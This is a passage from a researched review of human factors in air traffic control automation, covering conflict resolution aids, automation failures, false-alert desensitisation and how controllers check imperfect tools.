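Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2016), in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, tested a resolution adviser with 24 participants, half in medium traffic and half in heavy traffic. Each participant worked under four conditions: with a reliable adviser, with an unreliable adviser whose solution led to a new conflict after a short time, with one whose solution did so after a long time, and by hand.

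The adviser improved performance and reduced workload in both levels of traffic, even when it was unreliable. It did not reduce situation awareness, which is a person's understanding of where the aircraft are and what they will do next. Participants trusted the unreliable adviser less but depended on it just as much, and their performance did not decline.

This result and Metzger and Parasuraman's can both be true of one tool, though they look like opposites, because the two experiments mostly measured different things. Metzger and Parasuraman reported how controllers did on a conflict where the aid was no help, while the adviser result covers overall performance. A person may do better over a session and worse on the cases the tool gets wrong. An advisory also names an aircraft and a manoeuvre, so a user can check where that manoeuvre will lead, whereas a missed conflict prompts no check.

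When someone makes a mistake after bad advice, it is hard to tell whether the advice caused it, because they might have made the same mistake without it. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) shows how to tell by comparing accuracy with and without advice. Participants searched for targets while a headset displayed cues to the target's location, with one wrong cue for every six right ones. Without cues they were right 65% of the time, so people who ignored a wrong cue should have been right about as often, and lower accuracy suggests that they followed it. Accuracy fell sharply on the trials with wrong cues, for all three kinds of cue, which the researchers took as a sign of automation bias. Metzger and Parasuraman made a similar comparison and found that controllers did worse with the aid than by hand on the same conflict, so lack of skill cannot explain the difference.

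Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied an automated adviser's first failure in *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*. Compared with working by hand, the adviser improved conflict resolution by 13.7% and cut workload by 46.4%, but performance dropped when it first failed. Some participants also had a vertical situation display, which shows traffic from the side so that climbs and descents are easy to see. The awareness it gave them made up for 30% of the drop.

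In an experiment, the tool's first failure probably best resembles a failure at work, because participants have had no warning that the tool makes mistakes. After several failures in an hour, they expect more, and a tool in daily use would rarely fail that often.

### Letting the software do more

Automation can help at four stages, by collecting information, analysing it, recommending an action or carrying the action out. A tool has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or leaves less to the person at each stage. A conflict probe analyses traffic, a resolution adviser recommends a clearance, and a system that sent the clearance itself would have the highest degree of the three.

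Onnasch and colleagues pooled the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis and found that a higher degree of automation lowers workload and improves routine performance. But with more automation, people understand the situation less well and do worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall.

An early test in simulated air traffic control had a similar result. General Aviation News (2009) reports that the researcher Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple simulator with four levels of automation. When the system failed, those who had worked with more automation were worse at detecting collisions. She blamed overreliance and wanted designers to look for a type of automation that keeps the controller involved in decisions.

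Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, compared two degrees of automation. Each of their 204 student participants handled three half-hour scenarios, with about eight aircraft in the sector at a time. The scenarios contained 30 conflicts and 18 near misses, which were pairs of aircraft at the same altitude that came close but stayed farther apart than the separation minimum.

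For half of the students, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including near misses, and the student decided which pairs needed action. For the other half, the software solved conflicts by having one aircraft climb 1,000 feet. Both versions failed on the same six conflicts, so they were 80% reliable. The student had to notice each failure and step in.

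The two groups caught about the same share of the conflicts the software missed, but the students whose software normally solved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer. In that time, the two airliners on crossing tracks in the earlier example would come about 2.3 miles closer. The other students may have been faster because they had been judging highlighted pairs throughout, while the slower students had not needed to judge the conflicts the software solved. The faster students also raised more false alarms of their own, by trying to fix pairs that were not in conflict.

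Students trusted the software that solved conflicts by itself much more (by almost a full standard deviation) than the version that highlighted possible conflicts, although both failed on exactly the same conflicts. Some students may have counted highlighted near misses as errors, even though the researchers had told them that a highlight did not guarantee a conflict. The software that solved conflicts by itself also gave them fewer chances to disagree with it.

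Nobody in this experiment handled the main scenarios without software, so the results cannot show whether either version was better than no software. They do suggest that when two tools are equally reliable, people will be slower to take over from the one that does more of the work.

### Trust and workload just before a failure

Griffiths and colleagues also examined whether a person's state of mind predicts how well they cope with a failure. The task paused every three minutes so the students could rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the two ratings before each failure and compared the result with that student's average over the whole session.

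Students were less likely to solve a missed conflict when they felt busier than usual. Each extra point of workload divided the odds by 1.75, which would lower a 70% chance of solving the conflict to about 57%. Each extra point of fatigue divided the odds by 1.40. Each point of trust above a student's own average multiplied the odds by 1.36, which would raise a 70% chance to about 76%.

The result for trust is surprising if trust leads to complacency. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust reflected a better sense of when the software would succeed or fail. If so, trust and good monitoring would rise together. This is consistent with the British operations rooms, where controllers trusted their tools in some situations and checked them in others.

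But trust may not have caused the improvement. The researchers put each rating into a separate statistical model, so the model for trust did not control for workload. If students trusted the software less and performed worse when their workload was high, workload could explain part of the link between trust and success. Trust and skill could also both have grown with practice during the 90 minutes.

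Results are also inconsistent across experiments. In an earlier experiment by the same group, 102 students used the software that solved conflicts by itself, and they took over more slowly when their trust was above their own average. Among students with high trust in general, each extra point of trust added 9.79 seconds. The 2025 experiment did not reproduce this slowdown. When Griffiths and colleagues analysed the two versions separately, trust had no effect with the software that solved conflicts and helped only with the version that highlighted pairs.

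Workload is a somewhat better warning sign, because it predicted failures to step in with both versions of the software, but the earlier experiment found no effect of workload. A supervisor could not safely rely on a single rating of either kind to judge whether someone could take over from a failing tool.

### Is an imperfect aid better than none?

The experiments so far suggest that the answer depends on how often the aid is right. Rein and colleagues tried to find the break-even point by pooling 34 comparisons from 12 studies, each of which had tested people with and without an imperfect aid. They fitted a straight line to the results:

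benefit = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The line relates an aid's benefit, in standard deviations, to its reliability, as a proportion between 0 and 1. It crosses zero at 0.65, so an aid that is right less than 65% of the time would on average do more harm than good. An earlier analysis by Wickens and Dixon put this threshold at 70%.

The 65% figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 39% to 72%. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in benefit. People did worse with an aid than alone in only two of the studies, which came from the same research group and involved similar flying tasks. Without those two studies, the line would have no crossing point to estimate. Only two of the 34 comparisons involved air traffic controllers, and those are the 2010 results for the aid that missed conflicts and the one that gave false alerts.

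It is also unclear which pairs of aircraft to count when calculating a conflict probe's reliability. Most pairs are never in danger, and a probe that stays silent about them is right every time. FAA engineers had tested versions of the American probe on about 17,000 pairs that came within 25 miles of each other horizontally and 4,000 feet vertically. When Rein and colleagues counted all the harmless pairs on which the probe stayed silent, its reliability was above 72%, the top of the plausible range for break-even. When they left those pairs out, its reliability was below 39%, the bottom of that range.

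The same software can therefore pass or fail a 65% test depending on which results are counted. The earlier hypothetical probe would pass if all its results were counted, since 90% of them were right, but fail if only its warnings were counted, since only half of those were right. Rein and colleagues concluded that a harmless pair should be counted only if the absence of a warning about it gives the controller useful information.

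The break-even point also depends on the person using the aid. Suppose a controller finds a share *u* of conflicts without an aid, a share *c* when she has an aid and it is right, and a share *w* when she has one and it is wrong. The aid breaks even when its reliability is

(*u* − *w*) ÷ (*c* − *w*)

The figures in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| User and traffic | Without the aid | Aid right | Aid wrong | Break-even reliability |
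|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, light traffic | 75% | 95% | 50% | 56% |
| Experienced controller, light traffic | 95% | 99% | 80% | 79% |
| Experienced controller, heavy traffic | 80% | 97% | 55% | 60% |

Experienced controllers in light traffic need the most reliable aid because they already do well without one. They gain only 4 points when the aid is right and lose 15 when it is wrong. In heavy traffic they lose 25 points when it is wrong but gain 17 when it is right, so an aid can be less reliable and still help them.

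The evidence on workload seems mixed. Griffiths' students and the people watching automated displays were worse at catching failures when they were busier, but in Trapsilawati and colleagues' 2016 experiment, an imperfect automated adviser helped in both medium and heavy traffic. This could be because busy people miss more of the tool's errors but also need the tool more.

Even when an aid's accuracy is well above the break-even point, many of the conflicts a controller still misses can be ones the aid got wrong. With an aid that was right 95% of the time, the experienced controller in light traffic would miss about 2 conflicts in 100 instead of 5, but the aid would have been wrong about half of those she still missed. The aid would seem misleading to an investigator who looked only at the missed conflicts, even though it had more than halved their number.

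In direct comparisons, certified controllers benefited moderately from an aid that was right 75% of the time and gave false alerts, but hardly at all from one that was right 67% of the time and missed conflicts. An imperfect aid therefore seems better than none for overall performance if it is right about 75% of the time or more, especially in busy traffic. This does not hold for the individual conflicts that the aid misses.

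The calculation also treats every missed conflict as equally serious, though a controller may not. An aid that reduced the number of missed conflicts could still do more harm than good if the remaining ones were the hardest to recover from, for instance because the controller noticed them 12 seconds later.

### From students to controllers

Many of these results come from students and other novices. The students in Griffiths' experiment had half an hour of manual practice with the simulator and did not talk to pilots. They solved a conflict by clicking on the two aircraft, and the software climbed one of them, whereas a controller has to work out a clearance and issue it. Taking over from failed software is probably harder in a real sector, though controllers have years of experience.

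Some findings from novices seem to hold for professional controllers too. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) tested both groups in *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control*. A resolution adviser and a vertical display helped both groups at every traffic level tested, even when the adviser was imperfect. But experience does not prevent a faulty aid from hurting performance, since Metzger and Parasuraman's qualified controllers also did worse on a conflict when they had one.

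The size of the effects is less likely to carry over to controllers. If the table above is roughly right, skilled people gain less from a given tool and need it to be more reliable before it is worth having. A break-even point calculated mainly from data on students would then be too low for controllers, at least in light traffic.

A simulation at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse comes closest to testing how professionals cope when highly automated tools fail. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) had 20 professional controllers, average age 28, work three eight-minute phases. The analysis covers 17 of them because the other recordings were faulty. Each controller handled more than 15 aircraft and up to three conflicts at once.

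In the first phase, the controllers had a set of advanced tools, including one that separated conflicting aircraft by slightly changing their speeds. The researchers then removed the tools, leaving roughly what controllers use today. In the last phase, the tools came back but malfunctioned. The conflict solver marked aircraft as dealt with when it had not solved their conflict, and the software that predicts conflicts further ahead showed some conflicts that made no sense.

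Performance, the controllers' satisfaction with their own work, and the scores that expert observers gave them did not differ significantly between the three phases. Only 16% of the controllers' worst moments came during the malfunctions, compared with 42% in each of the other phases. The experiment is only weak evidence, though, that professionals cope well with failing tools.

One reason is the performance score, which Borghini and colleagues calculated by dividing the expert's rating by the controller's rating of their own work, then dividing the result by the time the controller took to answer a pop-up question. Controllers could therefore raise their scores by rating themselves lower. A controller whom the expert rated 4 out of 5, and who answered in four seconds, would score 0.25 if she rated herself 4 and 0.5 if she rated herself 2. The score also leaves out conflicts solved, warning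 time and losses of separation, which a malfunctioning conflict solver would be most likely to affect.

The order of the phases may also have hidden some of the harm. The malfunctions always came last, when the controllers had already worked the sector for 16 minutes and could have improved with practice. With 17 people and eight minutes per phase, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers designed it to relate brain activity to performance, and it may do that better than it measures the harm from a malfunction.

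Griffiths' students saw a failure every 15 minutes on average. A tool that met the 99.95% reliability some controllers demanded would fail about once in 2,000 advisories, or 50 sessions of 40. The people watching automated displays caught about as many failures at 95% reliability as at 70%, but that is weak evidence of how a controller would perform after months without seeing an error. To test this, an experimenter would have to let controllers work with a nearly perfect tool for weeks and then make it fail once.

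## Do frequent false alerts make controllers ignore true ones?

Most conflict alerts give controllers no information they need. The cry-wolf hypothesis predicts that controllers who get many false alerts will respond late to true ones, or not at all. Field studies of controllers have mostly not found this effect, but they include very few of the cases in which it would do harm.

### Why most alerts are false

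Controllers usually resolve conflicts more than two minutes before the aircraft would lose separation, so few are left at the two-minute mark. Engineers also set the alert to go off on slight evidence, because a missed conflict can kill people, while a false alert wastes only a few seconds. As a result, even good software gives mostly false alerts.

Suppose the software checks 10,000 pairs of aircraft, 20 of which would lose separation if nobody acted. The detection rates in this example are invented.

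| Threshold | Conflicts flagged | Conflicts missed | Harmless pairs flagged | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (flags 95% of conflicts and 2% of harmless pairs) | 19 | 1 | 200 | 9% |
| High (flags 70% of conflicts and 0.2% of harmless pairs) | 14 | 6 | 20 | 41% |

With the low threshold, the software classifies 98% of the pairs correctly, yet 91% of its alerts are false. The share of false alerts depends heavily on the base rate, or how common real conflicts are among the pairs checked. If controllers got better at solving conflicts early and only 10 were left, fewer than 5% of alerts would be true, even though the software hadn't changed.

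The high threshold removes 180 false alerts but misses 5 more conflicts. If controllers respond to every true alert, however many false ones they have seen, an engineer who thinks a miss is more than 36 times as bad as a false alert should choose the low threshold. But if the extra false alerts led controllers to ignore more than about a quarter of the true ones, they would act on fewer than 14 of the 19, and the high threshold would be safer.

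A controller can distrust an alert without ignoring it. If she knows that only about one alert in twelve is true, she can still look at every pair of aircraft the software flags. At five seconds a look, this would take only about a minute for each real conflict. The harm begins when she stops looking or puts it off. Most field evidence comes from voice recordings and radar tracks, which show what a controller told a pilot to do but not where she looked.

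### What controllers did when an alert went off

In 2006, three FAA vice-presidents asked for a study of safety alerts after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna, in which the controllers seemed not to have seen, heard or properly answered a warning. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) covers 36,705 conflict alerts and 11,744 low-altitude warnings, most of them from a single week. They came from five en-route centres and 17 terminal facilities, which handle traffic around airports. The centres sent data only from their two busiest hours of each day, when the software at an average centre issued about 220 conflict alerts an hour across all its sectors.

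The researchers could not examine every alert, so they mainly picked the sectors and hours with the most alerts. Analysts then listened to radio and telephone recordings from five minutes before each alert to five minutes after it, and noted whether the controller said anything that addressed the danger. They could do this for 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings.

| Type of alert | Alerts | No response | Estimated share that were unnecessary |
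|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, en route | 231 | 62% | up to 87% |
| Conflict, terminal | 376 | 44% | up to 81% |
| Low altitude, en route | 46 | 91% | up to 97% |
| Low altitude, terminal | 132 | 61% | up to 87% |

The last column adds the alerts that went off after the controller had already responded. Of the 394 aircraft in conflict alerts that got a response, 67% got it before the alert went off. For the en-route centres, the 62% with no response plus two-thirds of the remaining 38% makes about 87%. At these centres, 31% of conflict alerts lasted for a single radar update, 12 seconds or less. That is too short for any reaction to have taken effect, so either the controller had already acted or the danger passed by itself.

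Many alerts needed no response. At the centres, 52% of the aircraft in conflict alerts were military aircraft, training flights or helicopters whose paths the controllers had already arranged. When controllers did respond, they told the pilot about the other aircraft in 91% of cases and changed an aircraft's course or height much less often. The FAA's records contained no operational errors, such as a loss of separation, for any of the alerts in the selected sectors and hours.

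The estimate of 81% to 87% is probably too high. It comes mainly from sectors and hours with unusually many alerts, and some responses before an alert may have been routine instructions that happened to solve the problem. Analysts could tie only 18 of 125 initial control instructions directly to the conflict, although warnings to pilots about other traffic were more clearly responses to it.

Allendoerfer and colleagues concluded that the large number of nuisance alerts desensitises controllers. They based this on research in other fields, such as a study in which anaesthetists responded to 3.4% of the alarms in operating theatres. They could not test it with their own data because they classed an alert as a nuisance if the controller did not respond and no error followed. A true alert that a controller ignored would therefore also count as a nuisance if no error followed.

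They also argued that professionals do better without an aid that is less than 70% reliable, so the alerts need to improve dramatically before anyone can conclude that they help much. But, as with the conflict probe, the alerts' reliability depends on whether you count the times the tool was right not to alert, and the FAA's figures leave those out.

The timing of the later responses is harder to interpret. When the first response to an aircraft was a traffic warning given after the alert, it came a median of 78 seconds later. A desensitised controller would be slow, but so would one who looked at once, saw that the situation was not urgent and waited to see how it developed. None of these alerts ended in an error, so waiting seems to have been reasonable.

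### Were true alerts ignored where false ones were common?

To test for a cry-wolf effect, researchers need to check whether controllers respond worse to true alerts where false ones are more common. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) did this in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, using radar tracks of the aircraft in 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, how long that took and whether the pair lost separation.

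Wickens and colleagues found that 47% of the alerts were false. In the journal version, which covers 495 alerts, the figure is 45%, ranging from 28% to 58% between centres. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts did not leave more true alerts unanswered or respond to them later, and losses of separation were no more common there. The researchers concluded that there appeared to be no cry-wolf effect, and noticed that controllers often acted before the alert.

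This study is the best field evidence on the question, but it could have missed a small effect. About 263 of the alerts were true, or about 53 per centre if they were evenly spread. If controllers normally answered 80% of true alerts, a difference in response rates between two centres would have to be about 15 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The study is better evidence against a larger effect, such as controllers ignoring about a quarter of true alerts, which would cancel the benefit of a low threshold in the invented example.

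A comparison between centres also cannot detect an effect that all of them share. Even at the centre with the lowest rate, 28% of alerts were false. If that rate already slows controllers as much as a higher one would, controllers at the other four centres would respond no more slowly. Researchers would need a centre with hardly any false alerts to rule this out.

The two American studies report different rates of bad alerts mostly because they define them differently. Wickens and colleagues asked whether the aircraft were really in conflict, and found that about half the alerts were false. Allendoerfer and colleagues asked whether the controller needed the alert, and found that over four-fifths were unnecessary. A true alert can be unnecessary if it comes after the controller has already told the pilot to turn.

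The two figures can be roughly reconciled. Of 100 alerts, 47 are false. If controllers had already acted on 67% of the other 53, as in the FAA's data, only about 18 would give them new information, and the other 82 would be useless. Alerts for military aircraft in formation widen the gap because they are true but useless. The FAA team's count also depends on the definition of an unnecessary alert. The conference paper *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) counts only alerts without a response, which gives 62% for conflict alerts at the centres and 44% at the terminals.

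The two studies may also share some data. Both cover five en-route facilities, and the FAA team thanked Wickens for commenting on its analysis. The samples can't be identical, because the FAA team analysed responses to only 231 en-route conflict alerts, but both could come from the same recordings, which contained 14,968 such alerts. It is safer to treat the studies as two analyses of one American alerting system than as independent confirmation of each other.

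### Pilots in a laboratory

People who expect a cry-wolf effect often have in mind evidence like the experiment in Wickens and Colcombe (2007), *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. Two groups of 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box, a stand-in for flying. They also watched a small traffic display, where a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and had to click on any that would come within 3 miles. An alert to help them was right 75% of the time for both groups. In every 80 aircraft, it missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alerts for the first group, and missed 4 conflicts and gave 16 false alerts for the second.

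Wickens and Colcombe found a small cry-wolf effect. The group with more false alerts took about a second longer to respond when the flying task was easy, or when the alert had a middle level for doubtful cases, but there was no clear difference in response time over all conditions. That group was also far better at telling conflicts from harmless aircraft, scoring 3.38 compared with 1.89 on a standard measure where 0 is guessing, and its errors on the flying task were about 11% smaller. The researchers could not fully explain the gain in accuracy, but the slower responses may have given conflicts more time to become obvious.

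The results on flying are inconsistent. Colcombe's dissertation reports that aids with more false alarms made people worse at a simultaneous tracking task. An alerting system that rarely misses lets people attend to other work, but each false alert interrupts that work, and either effect can be larger.

Half of the aircraft in the published experiment posed real conflicts, so about 70% of the second group's alerts were true. Wickens and Colcombe warned that the small delay they saw could grow where real conflicts are rare and well under half of the alerts are true. Their pilots' alerts were true much more often than most controllers' alerts are.

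### Accidents

In 2006, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) expressed "serious concern" about controllers' alerts after studying 11 accidents in just over three years, the trade publication AIN reported in *NTSB: 'Serious Concern' with ATC Alerts*. According to Allendoerfer and colleagues, the board concluded that in every case the controllers had either not noticed the alert or not taken appropriate action.

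Only some of these failures could be due to a cry-wolf effect. A controller may also miss an alert because the sound is too quiet or the text on the radar screen is hard to read, so the board asked for alerts that reliably capture attention. The FAA team suspected that desensitisation had contributed, since people who have learned to tune out a sound may not notice it at all. The two problems need different fixes, and making an alert louder could do harm if controllers miss it because they hear it too often.

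Some staff have found the alerts unbearable. An accident investigation found that someone at an FAA facility had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. But controllers sometimes pass on alerts they distrust. In one of the recordings, a pilot asked why he got low-altitude alerts when he flew the approach exactly as published. The controller explained that the system had the wrong safe altitudes for the area, that he was required to pass on the warning anyway, and that he didn't know whether anyone would ever fix it. A pilot who hears this explanation has good reason to take the next warning less seriously.

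Investigators choose accidents because something went wrong, so 11 accidents cannot show how often controllers ignore true alerts. The FAA study found no errors among 1,573 conflict alerts, but that result is statistically compatible with a real rate of up to about one error in 520 alerts. At that rate, the 36,705 conflict alerts in the full data would include about 70 errors. An effect too rare to appear in any field sample could still contribute to several accidents a year.

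More recent American work by Ruskin, Corvin and colleagues, *Alarms, alerts, and warnings in air traffic control* (2021), draws on incident reports that people in aviation send to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. They write that excessive or misleading signals can slow responses and make them less frequent. Incident reports are useful for learning how an alert can fail, but people report events that went badly, so the reports also cannot be used to calculate the share of true alerts that controllers ignore.

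### Three hundred and thirteen false alerts out of 315

The highest recent rate of false alerts comes from an upper-airspace control system in West Africa. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) had three experienced controllers review all 315 conflict alerts from January to November 2023. Only two were valid, so 99.4% were false (the paper misprints this as 99.9%).

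In 229 of the false alerts, the system displayed one aircraft as two. It combines radar with positions that aircraft broadcast, and it showed a duplicate when the two sources did not line up. Another 29 alerts involved two such duplicates and no real aircraft. The other 55 false alerts involved two aircraft that were safely apart. Controllers helped cause some of these by closing an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left their airspace, apparently to reduce their workload.

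The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers. About 27% said they inhibited the false alerts because there were so many, and 73% said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it. Nearly three-quarters said false alerts increased their workload, and 38% said the alerts harmed their awareness of the traffic.

The survey asked how controllers usually respond to false alerts, so the 27% does not necessarily show a cry-wolf effect. A controller who sees two labels on one aircraft is right to dismiss the warning. Rod Howell, who investigated such split tracks for several air traffic providers, wrote that even the less common kind, in which the duplicate carries a garbled identification code, is easy to recognise on a radar display. But a controller who has dismissed dozens of these warnings might dismiss the next one before checking whether it shows one aircraft or two. The survey can't show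 whether that happens, because the researchers did not measure response times, and two valid alerts in 11 months would have been too few to draw conclusions from.

False alerts can be common in absolute number or as a share of all alerts. The West African system gave about one alert a day, almost none of them true, while a busy American centre had hundreds an hour, perhaps half of them true. If controllers learn from the share of alerts that are false, the West African ones should be more inclined to ignore them, but if frequent interruptions wear people down, the Americans should be. Nobody has compared how quickly the two groups respond to a true alert. Diack and colleagues found no incidents, and they suggest that controllers anticipated conflicts using other, more reliable tools, including a conflict probe that looks further ahead.

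### When the controller sees it first

Controllers in all three field studies seem to have relied mainly on seeing conflicts for themselves. In the FAA's data, when a warning about traffic preceded a conflict alert, it did so by a median of 95 seconds. That would explain why false alerts do so little visible harm. If a controller has already turned one of the aircraft, whether she believes the alert that follows doesn't affect safety.

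Distrust may even be part of the reason, because a controller who expects little from the alert has to keep looking for conflicts herself. EUROCONTROL wants controllers to do this, which is why it calls the alert a safety net. If so, false alerts interrupt her but also help by discouraging her from depending on the software. The field studies can't separate the effect of distrust from ordinary skill, because controllers learned to search for conflicts before any software did it for them.

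Anticipating conflicts doesn't help when the controller has overlooked one, which is the situation the alert exists for. Such cases are very hard to find in the data. Controllers responded to 394 aircraft in conflict alerts. For 130 of these, the first response came after the alert, and most of those responses were unhurried. The first response was an instruction clearly addressing the conflict for only three aircraft, and it came a median of about 4 seconds after the alert. These three are the clearest examples of an alert prompting controllers to act, and they acted quickly despite the false alerts. That is encouraging, but it can't show how many others they would have missed.

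The protection could also weaken as tools take over more of the search for conflicts. Griffiths' students were slower to step in when the software normally solved conflicts for them, and a controller who has stopped looking for conflicts will notice fewer before an alert goes off. She would then depend on the alert more often, so any reluctance to believe it would matter more than it did in 2007.

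## Do past errors make controllers check more, and does the checking slow traffic?

A controller who has seen a tool fail may start to ignore it, or she may keep using it but check its advice against the radar and her other tools. In this second case, past errors could permanently reduce throughput only if they make controllers check more, the checking continues after engineers fix the fault, and it takes time that controllers need for other aircraft.

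### Checking after an error

The most direct evidence comes from 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave them an automated aid that named the cause of each fault, such as a leaking valve, and made the repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The display hid the tank levels, flow rates and graphs needed to check the aid. Clicking on an item revealed it for ten seconds and let the computer record what the student looked at. The students also had two side tasks, one of which was to log the carbon dioxide level every minute.

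The aid gave half of the students a wrong first diagnosis. It then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early error opened 97.4% of the items they needed to check the correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early error followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44.

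One error therefore made people check more, but the increase was small, partly because there was little room for it. The early error closed about two-thirds of the gap between 92% and full checking. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey explain in *Misuse of automation*, the conference version of the paper, that they had warned all the students that the aid was imperfect and told them always to cross-check it.

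The two groups also did not differ significantly in how long they took to accept or reject a diagnosis. If a check involves three items and each takes four seconds to open and read, a 5.4-percentage-point increase in checking would add about two-thirds of a second per diagnosis, which could easily have gone undetected.

Missed faults had a different effect from wrong diagnoses. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 23 students in a similar simulation. During training, about half of them used an aid that failed to report two of ten faults, while the rest were only told that this could happen. Students who had experienced the misses later opened 19.1 items a minute while the aid was silent, compared with 14.4 for the others. But both groups checked the aid's diagnoses equally, opening about 60% of the relevant items.

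Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that had the opposite result. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor more when the aid reported nothing. If controllers react the same way, a missed conflict will make them search more for conflicts that a probe hasn't flagged, and a bad resolution advisory will make them examine the next advisory more closely.

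In Bahner and colleagues' test, 80% of the students who had only heard a warning overlooked the first fault the aid missed, compared with 18% of those who had already experienced misses. When the aid missed another fault three faults later, the figures were 22% and 18%, so a single miss had nearly eliminated a difference that the warning had not.

### Looking without seeing

Opening the right information does not guarantee a proper check. In a separate experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues found that 18 followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened all the information needed to recognize the error. The fault was not hard to identify, since 93% of the students working without an aid identified it correctly.

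The students who caught the error spent longer on each item when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who followed the aid kept their usual pace. In the larger experiment, five students opened all the necessary items but still followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, and four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A log of clicks or eye movements could therefore overstate how much a controller checks. Such checking would also be especially bad in a busy sector, because it takes time without catching errors.

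Some evidence suggests that an error does not make people careful enough. General Aviation News reports that Sethumadhavan expected one automation failure to make the users of her air traffic simulator more cautious, so she gave them another scenario with a second failure. Those working with more automation were still less aware of the traffic and slower to notice the failure. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, which appears to be the thesis behind the article, links slow detection to poorer awareness of the aircraft's altitudes and destinations. The gap between the groups could have remained even if everyone became more careful after the first failure, so this does not contradict the Berlin results. It suggests that seeing a failure doesn't make up for having stopped following the traffic.

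Evidence from working controllers comes from interviews, such as the remark to Procter and Rouncefield about taking more care where a tool had gone wrong before. This is extra checking after an error, but only in some situations, and nobody has measured how much time it takes. It also seems that nobody has recorded what controllers look at before and after a tool fails.

### How long the checking lasts

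In Manzey and colleagues' longer sessions, trust fell sharply after the early error and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking stayed at its higher level throughout the two hours. The researchers concluded that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust.

This does not show that checking continues after a fault has gone, because nobody repaired the aid or told the students it had improved. They knew it could be wrong, and it did go wrong again at the end, so they were right to keep checking. Two hours is also short compared with the years a controller may use a tool, as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge in discussing the limits of laboratory work.

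Continued checking has two main explanations. It may be a habit, with the person following a routine learned after the error, whatever they now believe about the tool. Or the person may still think the tool is wrong often enough to justify a check.

Much of the evidence is consistent with people reasoning about when to check. In a separate experiment, 56 students gradually stopped opening items that were useful but not essential, and kept opening the essential ones. They checked less thoroughly when a complicated fault made checking laborious, especially if their aid did the most work for them. Bahner and colleagues' students increased their checking only for the function that had failed. Balfe and colleagues found a similar pattern among experienced railway signallers, who agreed that their software worked well when trains ran normally but strongly disagreed that it worked well during disruption.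 They kept using it, and probably took over in the situations where they did not trust it.

The students who kept checking but paid little attention to the results seemed to act more from habit. Continuing to check as trust recovered could be entirely sensible if a wrong diagnosis is much worse than the effort of a check, though it also resembles habit.

### When a check is worth the time

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models of monitoring in which people are more likely to look at information if it is valuable and less likely if it is costly to get. For a controller with a piece of advice, this gives a simple rule. Checking pays when

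chance that the advice is wrong × cost of accepting wrong advice > cost of the check

Some controllers in EUROCONTROL's trials demanded 99.95% reliability, which allows one wrong piece of advice in 2,000. If each check takes 15 seconds, a controller would spend 8 hours and 20 minutes on checks for every wrong piece of advice. If only one in ten of those errors would cause a loss of separation and the rest would do no harm, preventing each loss of separation would take about 83 hours of checking. An air traffic service would surely give up two weeks of one controller's work to stop two airliners from coming too close, so checking is worthwhile when separation is at stake, even with a very reliable tool.

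Whether a check is worthwhile can depend on how busy the controller is, because it takes her attention off the rest of the sector as well as taking 15 seconds. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she overlooks something equally dangerous during the check, checking advice that is wrong 1 time in 2,000 does more harm than good. A check that finds only half the errors, perhaps because she looks at an error without noticing it, is worth half as much.

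Checking whether advice is efficient is much less valuable than checking whether it is safe. If 1 advisory in 20 sends an aircraft on an unnecessary 27-mile detour, the average loss is about 10 seconds of flying per advisory, less than the 15 seconds the check takes. If a second of flying and a second of the controller's time are worth the same, she should check advice only for safety and accept some detours.

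Under this rule, trust can also recover while checking stays the same. A controller might think after an error that a tool is wrong 1 time in 20, and months later think it is wrong 1 time in 100. Her trust has risen, but if checking is worthwhile whenever the tool is wrong more than 1 time in 2,000, she should still check every advisory. The Berlin students may have been in the same position.

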